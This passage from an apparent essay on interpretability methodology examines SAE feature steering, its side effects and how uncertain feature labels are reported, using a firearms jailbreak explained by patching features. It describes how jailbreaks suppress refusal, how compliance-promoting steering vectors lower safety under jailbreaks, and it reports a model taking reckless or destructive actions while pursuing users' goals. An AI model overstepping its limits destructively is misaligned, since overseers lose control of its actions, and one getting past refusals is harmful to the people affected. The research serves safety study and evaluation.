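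Amplifying a feature with a clear label can also damage a model. O'Brien and colleagues amplified one that made the model discuss Western philosophy, whatever the question. Accuracy fell even further in some tests, and the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. CC-Delta did much less damage to general knowledge. At the 10-point setting, Llama lost less than one point on MMLU and about seven on instruction following. CC-Delta spreads its change over many features, often tens or hundreds, while O'Brien's group held a single feature at a high value. The models and layers also differ, so it's hard to say which of these factors explains the gap.

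Benchmarks of harmless prompts can miss a more serious problem. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) tested whether steering changes only what it should, a property they call specificity. General specificity means that fluency and unrelated abilities survive. Control specificity means that closely related behaviour survives, and robust specificity means that it still survives under unusual conditions such as jailbreaks. They examined vectors that stop models from refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. They adapted every method to preserve a closely related behaviour, the refusal of harmful requests.

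Most methods passed the first two checks. In Llama-3.1-8B, safety on plain harmful requests was 0.97 without steering, and steering changed it by −0.10 to +0.01, depending on the method. When Goyal and Daumé added jailbreak text to the requests, safety was 0.55 without steering, and steering lowered it by 0.19 to 0.30. Safety on jailbreak requests fell in all 20 combinations of five methods and four models. They attribute this to jailbreaks moving the activations for harmful requests close to those for harmless ones, so a vector that promotes compliance with harmless requests also promotes compliance with jailbreak requests.

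These vectors push towards compliance, so the result doesn't transfer directly to patches that restore refusal. The matching check for those patches would use harmless requests in unusual forms, such as a long role-play about cooking. Goyal and Daumé also left out SAE steering. Still, researchers built these vectors for a known purpose, using examples of it, and they couldn't tell from this where the vectors would fail.

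Beating matched controls doesn't show that steering leaves a model's other abilities intact. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) chose CAA settings that kept losses on a set of capability tests within limits, then tried the same settings on new tasks. The steering clearly beat vectors of the same size and vectors built from shuffled labels, but it could still damage abilities outside the original tests. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma-2 models. No activation steering method expressed the requested concepts more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects. When prompts were in other languages, the intended effect often remained, but the replies became less fluent and less relevant.

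Developers can predict some side effects of steering without labels. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steered along 300 features in each of four models and measured how consistent each feature's effect was across contexts and how much it disturbed other features. Duan then tried to predict both outcomes from statistics available before steering. Useful statistics included crowding, meaning how many other features had similar decoder directions. The predictions beat simple baselines based on how often or how strongly a feature fires, but the best predictors differed between models. In Llama-3.1-8B, features that Duan's method rated as clean disturbed other features less but were not more consistent. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) likewise proposes that safety teams flag features in crowded regions before steering along them. *Forecasting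 Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) starts from measured effects, recording how steering one behaviour changes 67 behaviours in three models.

### Can a claim be testable without a label?

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the general case for the second view in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. Debugging a model means finding the internal cause of a fault and changing it. They argue that this works only if the claim about the cause is falsifiable, that is, if some test could prove it wrong. For a feature, they require a stable unit, predictable effects when it is changed, and clear criteria for success and failure.

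Some researchers think current features often fall short in three ways. Changing one feature may affect several behaviours, which makes its role unclear. The same change may work on one input and fail on a similar one. Several features may also influence the same behaviour, with no principled way to decide which is the real cause. A developer who changes such a feature to correct a fault may therefore have adjusted something that only accompanies the fault.

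Lee and colleagues illustrate the risk with a translation model. Suppose that in its training data all doctors are men and all men are doctors. A neuron that makes the model choose masculine words could then be responding to "doctor" or to "male", and every training example would fit both readings. If it responds to "doctor", the model is biased and the neuron is a sensible place to intervene, but if it responds to "male", the neuron is only part of how the model handles grammatical gender. Only examples outside the training data, such as a female doctor, can show which reading is right. Similarly, researchers who look only at short harmless questions cannot tell whether #30002 responds to "harmless question" or to "end of a short question".

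The argument doesn't fully support the second view, because a claim can be falsifiable without a label. The claim "Adding this vector raises Llama's safety score by at least five points on persona jailbreaks and lowers no benchmark by more than ten" involves no concepts, but one experiment could refute it. Such a claim applies only to the kind of prompts it names, but a tested label also lets researchers make predictions about prompts nobody has tried, which is what Lee and colleagues want from interpretability. They doubt that SAEs can provide this yet. They compare four families of methods and give SAEs a "maybe" for falsifiability and for prediction, and a fail for reproducibility.

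### Blocking, predicting, auditing and explaining

How much an unclear label matters depends on what someone wants to do with the feature.

| Use | Can behavioural testing stand in for a label? |
|---|---|
| Blocking a known attack | Yes, if the tests cover side effects and fresh examples of the attack |
| Predicting new attacks | Partly: tests on unseen attack types estimate how well a defence transfers, but not where it will fail |
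| Auditing a model | Partly: tests can confirm a suspected problem, but someone first has to suspect it |
| Explaining one incident | No, though tests can check a proposed explanation |

CC-Delta is a reasonable example to follow for blocking a known attack. Its developers can measure how many attacks get through and what drawbacks the defence has. They would have to repeat the measurements whenever the model or its users change, and include the harmless but unusual prompts that standard benchmarks leave out. A label might suggest which prompts to include, but the decision to deploy would still depend on the measurements. It should also depend on whether a safety reminder could block the attack with fewer drawbacks.

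Predicting new attacks is harder with an unlabeled feature. CC-Delta's results on unseen attacks are encouraging, but an average over seven attack types doesn't show which new attack will succeed. A label can at least suggest which attacks to test. Kumar and Ahuja's layer-11 explanation of the firearms jailbreak includes a feature for requests to generate code. If that label is right, other jailbreaks that present a harmful request as a programming task should activate the same feature, and lowering it should help restore refusal. If neither happens, the label has failed, and developers have learned this from a short test before relying on the feature as a warning sign.

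An audit may need to find a problem that nobody has thought of, and SAEs may be better suited to this than to steering. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish discovering unknown concepts from acting on known ones. Most of the disappointing results for SAEs involve known concepts. For example, in 113 classification tasks, classifiers using SAE features did no better than those using the model's activations directly. The successes involve questions whose answers nobody could specify in advance, such as which concepts in a headline predict clicks.

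An unreliable feature does less harm in discovery than in steering. In discovery, the label becomes a hypothesis that researchers can test without the SAE. If a feature suggests that headlines about surprise get more clicks, they can mark those headlines themselves and count the clicks, so it matters little that the feature missed some of them. Steering has no such second step, so an unreliable feature directly makes the result worse. An auditor can therefore start from a doubtful label if someone tests it before it goes into the findings. A feature with no label can still pick out prompts worth reading.

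CC-Delta seems to be an exception because it acts on a known problem, but it uses the SAE to discover which features change and then steers with an ordinary vector. Assogba and colleagues suspect that earlier attempts at SAE steering did badly because they used only a handful of features and trusted the labels too much. Peng, Movva and colleagues don't rule out successful SAE steering, and they cite Arad's group, who improved steering by selecting features for their effect on the output.

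A clear label matters most for explaining a single incident. Further runs on the firearms jailbreak could establish that changing the end-of-turn marker restores refusal, by how much, and in combination with which other patches. This would help someone repair the model. But someone who asks why the jailbreak worked wants to know what the model represented differently, and they cannot learn that from "the strength along #30002 was 0.70 too low". Behavioural tests can help choose between candidate answers, but someone has to propose those answers first.

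## How should an uncertain label be reported?

Most readers see a jailbreak explained in a sentence or two of a summary. Kumar and Ahuja, for example, describe the firearms jailbreak by saying that "a refusal concept associated with harmful prompts was suppressed". They measured the strength along a direction, but they got the label "refusal concept" from reading example texts, and they state the measurement and the label with equal confidence.

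### Four statements to keep apart

A full account of a patched feature contains four statements: what the researchers changed and how far the output moved, where the feature fires, what changing it does on other prompts, and what it means. Each needs its own evidence. For #30002, the last feature patched at layer 3, they would look like this:

| Statement | What the evidence supports for #30002 |
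|---|---|
| Change and result | Raising the strength by 0.70 at the end-of-turn marker, after four other patches, lowered the KL divergence from 0.77 to 0.40 and made the first token match the original refusal |
| Where it fires | On end-of-turn markers after generally harmless questions, in Kumar and Ahuja's reading; unknown for this jailbreak |
| Effect on other prompts | Unknown |
| Interpretation | "Harmless question", which does not predict the effect, or "end of a short, direct question", which is untested |

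The sentence "Strengthening a 'harmless question' concept restored refusal" describes the change by its interpretation, which makes it hard for a reader to question the interpretation without seeming to question the result. It also omits that nobody has tried the change on another prompt.

### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, give a general argument for this separation. They want researchers to state exactly which quantity would answer their question, and then check whether their evidence can determine it. They sort questions by Pearl's causal ladder, a ranking from the theory of causal inference, and use refusal as an example:

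- **Association:** do certain activations predict refusal? If so, researchers can say that refusal is readable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it.
- **Intervention:** does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? If so, the change works under the tested conditions, but it may not be the only mechanism or work on new jailbreaks.
- **Counterfactual:** would a certain change have made the model refuse this particular jailbreak? A positive answer holds for that run only.

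Evidence for one kind of claim doesn't establish a claim further down the list, because the evidence is also consistent with other explanations. If a layer's activations predict refusal, the layer may cause the refusal, or an earlier layer may cause both the activations and the refusal. Only an intervention can distinguish these possibilities.

LOCA's evidence is counterfactual for its patches but only associational for its labels. Researchers can rerun the same jailbreak with the patches in place and observe what the model would have done. A sentence that joins patch and label therefore makes the label sound better supported than it is, because the reader will assume the evidence for the patch also covers the label.

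Joshi and colleagues had a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, compare 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. In about half of the claims, the wording could suggest more than the method supports. This figure is rough, since estimates ranged from 34% to 66% when seven models repeated the task with fixed instructions. Joshi and colleagues stress that the study measures wording and does not show that the findings are wrong.

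One research group's instructions for raters treat "encodes" as one of the strongest claims, but its checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of mere association. Readers of a jailbreak explanation therefore can't be expected to know which meaning is intended.

### Three grades of label

A simple remedy is to give each label a grade and let the grade limit the wording.

| Grade | Evidence required | Wording |
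|---|---|---|
| None | An effect, but no pattern in the texts that activate the feature | The feature number only |
| Tentative | A pattern in typical as well as top examples, with at least one rival reading stated | "Mostly fires on ..." |
| Tested | Correct predictions, on new prompts, of when the feature fires and what changing it does; better results than matched controls and the rival label | A name, with the model, prompts and output for which it holds |

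If a label predicts firing but not the effect, it stays tentative, and the failed prediction should be reported with it. By these rules, #21337 has no label. Kumar and Ahuja's other labels are at best tentative, since they come from reading examples and nobody has tested them on new prompts.

Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, use a different set of grades. Their model estimates the direction of neutrinos from light flashes recorded by sensors in Antarctic ice. They trained an SAE with 1,024 features on the model's activations and graded the features in three steps. A feature is a "candidate" if it is associated with some property of the events, such as brightness. It becomes "validated" if the association holds on new events and remains after matching for other properties, such as the number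 of light pulses. It becomes "causal" if changing it also moves a particular output more than matched controls do. They fixed the thresholds for each step before running it.

In the neutrino study, "causal" is the closest equivalent of "tested". "Candidate" and "validated" both describe only when a feature fires, so a validated label would still be tentative in the scheme above. This strict standard makes sense because an explanation of a jailbreak uses the label to account for an effect, and the neutrino results show that knowing when a feature fires can reveal little about its effects. Feature 640 fires on bright events with few partly recorded pulses. It passed validation easily, yet removing it changed the error in the estimated direction by only 0.03 degrees. Replacing the whole activation with an average moved the estimate by 56 degrees.

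Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues then trained a second output on the same activations to predict the size of the error. Removing feature 640 raised this prediction by roughly a third. The feature was therefore causal for the predicted error but irrelevant to the first output, and the team always names the output when it calls a feature causal. Reports on refusal should also name the output, because a label tested on the first token of a reply has not been tested on the whole reply.

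Feature 973 is more like #30002. Its average activation rises with brightness, but it separates individual bright events from dim ones barely better than guessing, so it failed validation. Setting it to zero still increased the error by 15 degrees on bright events and 11 degrees on dim ones. The error also grew when the team strengthened the feature, which is hard to explain if the model uses it as a measure of brightness.

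The neutrino scale has no regular place for such a feature, because a feature must be validated before it can count as causal. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues call feature 973 a "support" feature and report its effect without claiming to know its meaning. Under the three grades, it would be graded "none" and have no label, but its effect would still be reported in full. The grade applies only to the label and does not measure how much the feature matters.

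Physicists can also test labels more easily because they can measure the brightness of an event, whereas no instrument measures harmlessness. To test a label in jailbreak research, researchers need people to judge the new prompts first, without knowing how the feature responds to them.

### Taking the names away

The worry about suggestive names long predates SAEs. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) criticised programmers who gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". In a passage quoted in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), he wrote that a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he needed to show, and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott advised calling the loop "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believes that it understands something.

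*Truly Part of You*, on Read the Sequences, retells another of his examples. A program records that happiness is a state of mind by linking a node named HAPPINESS to one named STATE-OF-MIND. The link looks much less impressive if the programmer renames the second node G1073, so that it reads "happiness is a G1073".

SAE features already have meaningless codes, so the test for them is to delete the labels. The layer-3 explanation of the firearms jailbreak then contains nothing about harmlessness, only that the first token changes when #21337 is lowered at "fabric", #66275 is lowered at "assistant", #105801 is lowered at two places with full stops, and #30002 is raised at the end-of-turn marker.

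This shows that the conclusion about harmlessness depends entirely on the labels, so they need evidence of their own. It doesn't prove the labels wrong, since deleting correct labels would have the same result. Anyone can at least look up texts that activate an SAE feature such as #66275, whereas the node for happiness had nothing inside it.

### Two claims reworded

Kumar and Ahuja published their raw labels in an appendix, along with the token, size of the change and resulting KL divergence for every patch. They also say in the main text that they probably misread #30002. Both were good decisions because they let readers compare the interpretation with the material behind it.

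In that comparison, the word "harmless" appears more often in the main text than in the appendix's raw labels. The appendix describes #125009, one of the two features patched at layer 11, as firing on tokens that follow a request to generate code. The main text describes these as "harmless requests" about code. The raw label of #66275 doesn't mention harm either. Only #105801 (full stops in text about chemical companies) and #30002 are described as harmless in both places.

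The largest step concerns #21337. Although this feature has no clear pattern, Kumar and Ahuja infer from the patched token that "the model believes fabricating this information is harmless". A version limited to the evidence could read:

> At layer 3, the first patch lowers the strength along feature #21337 by 0.79 at the token "fabric", part of "fabricating". The texts that activate this feature show no clear pattern, so it has no label. The token is part of an instruction to invent missing information, but no experiment has tested whether that instruction matters here.

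To write about a belief, researchers would at least have to show that the patch also changes the model's answer when they ask it whether inventing the information is harmful.

The other claim is that the later patches mainly weaken "harmless, continuation-related concepts", and that the jailbreak works by strengthening harmless concepts. A more careful version is:

The next three patches lower the strength along two features, and the KL divergence falls from 4.03 to 0.77. One feature mostly fires on text about newsletters, cookies, logins and email subscriptions, and the other mostly fires on full stops in text about chemical companies. Both labels are tentative at best. Both kinds of text are generally harmless, but most text is too, and no comparison shows that harmlessness is why these patches worked.

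The missing comparison would lower, at the same tokens, features that also fire on harmless text but that LOCA did not select. If this helped just as much, harmlessness would become a more plausible explanation, although general disturbance could also explain the result. If it didn't help, whatever the selected features have in common must be narrower.

### What to publish

The table lists the information readers need to check an uncertain label and how much of it Kumar and Ahuja provide for the firearms example.

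| Detail | Why it matters | Firearms example |
|---|---|---|
| Model and SAE version | A feature number is valid for one trained dictionary only | Published |
| Layer, token and feature number | Others can repeat the patch and look up the feature | Published |
| Size of the change, and the output before and after | Shows how much each patch did | Published, except the KL divergence before the first patch |
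| Whether the feature fires at that token | The label describes texts on which it fires | Not published |
| Typical as well as top examples | The strongest examples may be unusual | Short labels; Neuronpedia shows activating texts |
| Controls for the label, including failed ones | Shows which rival readings are still possible | None |
| Share of features left unlabelled | Shows whether the labelled ones are exceptions | One of six |

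The neutrino study shows why a feature's top examples are not enough to label it. Events with few partly recorded pulses were 15.4 times as common among the events that activated feature 640 most strongly as in the whole sample. For feature 946 the figure was 15.2, so a labeller who looked only at the strongest examples would have given both features the same name. But feature 946 fired on only 1.4% of events, and after matching for other properties it was about as good as chance at distinguishing the two kinds of event. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues therefore rejected it.

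They also published the rejection. Their table lists 13 leading candidates, including the nine that failed, so readers can see how often a promising association was rejected. The team reports failed replications too. A feature for events dominated by partly recorded pulses passed every available check in the main SAE, but in three SAEs trained with other seeds, its counterpart either failed or did not exist.

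The layer matters for a similar reason. The final-layer SAE had no valid feature for depth in the detector, while an SAE for the second layer had an almost perfect one. A reader told only that "the SAE has no feature for depth" might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent it.

The share of unlabelled features is the easiest item to leave out, because papers tend to discuss the features they can interpret. The neutrino paper states openly that most of its 1,024 features matched none of the properties the team tested. Kumar and Ahuja interpret only one jailbreak in detail, the firearms example, so its share of one in six is weak evidence about other jailbreaks. If they labelled the patches for 50 randomly chosen jailbreaks and reported the share without a label, readers could tell whether the example is typical.

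In their checklist for authors, Joshi and colleagues also include the alternatives that the study has not ruled out and the limits beyond which its claim no longer applies. For #30002, the alternative would be "end of a short, direct question", and the limits would be "one jailbreak, one layer, first token only".

### How a laboratory words its findings

AI companies report on features in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on "transgressive action" features, with the label in quotation marks. This is good practice because it reminds readers that someone chose the name. The section's heading also refers to a "dual role" of these features, which suggests that readers can't tell what the features do from the name alone.

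*White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the card, lists other labels, including "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", and reports that the researchers used gradients to find the features with causal influence. The guilt feature might fire as readily on descriptions of guilt in a novel as on any guilt of the model's own, so its label may lead readers to think wrongly that the model feels guilty. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* more cautiously describes features "related to" concealment, but that phrase is vague. It could refer to when the features fire, what they cause, or both.

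Anthropic makes a stronger claim in its summary of tests of a later model, Claude Mythos 5. The model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals, and Anthropic writes that its interpretability analyses "indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive".

"Aware" is too strong a word for a finding about features. It could mean that features labelled "transgressive" fire during these actions, or that this information affects what the model does, which only an intervention could show. Many readers will take it to mean that the model knows it is doing wrong in the way a person would, which no experiment on SAE features could establish. Even if such a feature fires when the model deletes files, it might do so simply because many texts about deleting files describe something forbidden, much as a code feature may respond to the vocabulary of "Developer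 Mode".

The label's meaning affects how developers can use the features. If the features merely fire during destructive actions, developers could use them as an alarm. If they also help to cause or prevent those actions, developers might change the behaviour by changing the features. It would be clearer to write that features labelled "transgressive action" fire more strongly during destructive actions than during similar permitted ones, if the analyses found that, and then to describe what happened when researchers changed the features.

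Outsiders also depend more on the wording of the Mythos Preview system card than on that of the LOCA paper. Anyone can download Llama and repeat Kumar and Ahuja's patches, but Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Reporting typical examples and failed controls is therefore more useful in a system card than in a paper about an open model.

### Can such a report still be readable?

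Readers remember names far better than numbers like #66275 and #105801. A report can use short names as long as they describe when a feature fires and leave out its supposed role. For example, "the chemical full-stop feature (tentative)" is easy to remember, marks the uncertainty in one word, and doesn't suggest that the feature represents harmlessness.

Careful reporting does not require adding "may" and "suggests" to every sentence, although the complaint about qualifications assumes it does. Joshi and colleagues told their raters to ignore such words when judging how strong a claim was, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". This seems right, because a hedge lowers the confidence in a claim without clarifying the claim. The reworded versions above describe what happened and what is missing without using "may" or "might". The first has about 50 words, and the passage it replaces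 has nearly 70. The second is more than twice as long as the original, but most of the extra words are details that could go in a table.

Lack of space doesn't seem to cause overstatement either. In the study of 186 claims, 53% were worded too strongly both in abstracts, where space is limited, and in the rest of the papers.

Technical details need not take up much room. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) proposes a ten-item checklist for methods that score how much each input contributed to a prediction. The checklist doesn't cover SAEs, but the problem is similar, because the scores depend on choices that readers rarely see. The paper's sample report, for a model that predicts loan defaults, covers all ten items in one paragraph of roughly a hundred words. It includes a known weakness of the method, which understates the joint effect of two inputs because they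 are correlated.

A paragraph like that can go below the main text for readers who want to check the work. The summary needs only the result and the label's grade. For the firearms jailbreak at layer 3, the summary could read, "Five small changes made the reply begin like a refusal. It is unclear what the changed features represent."
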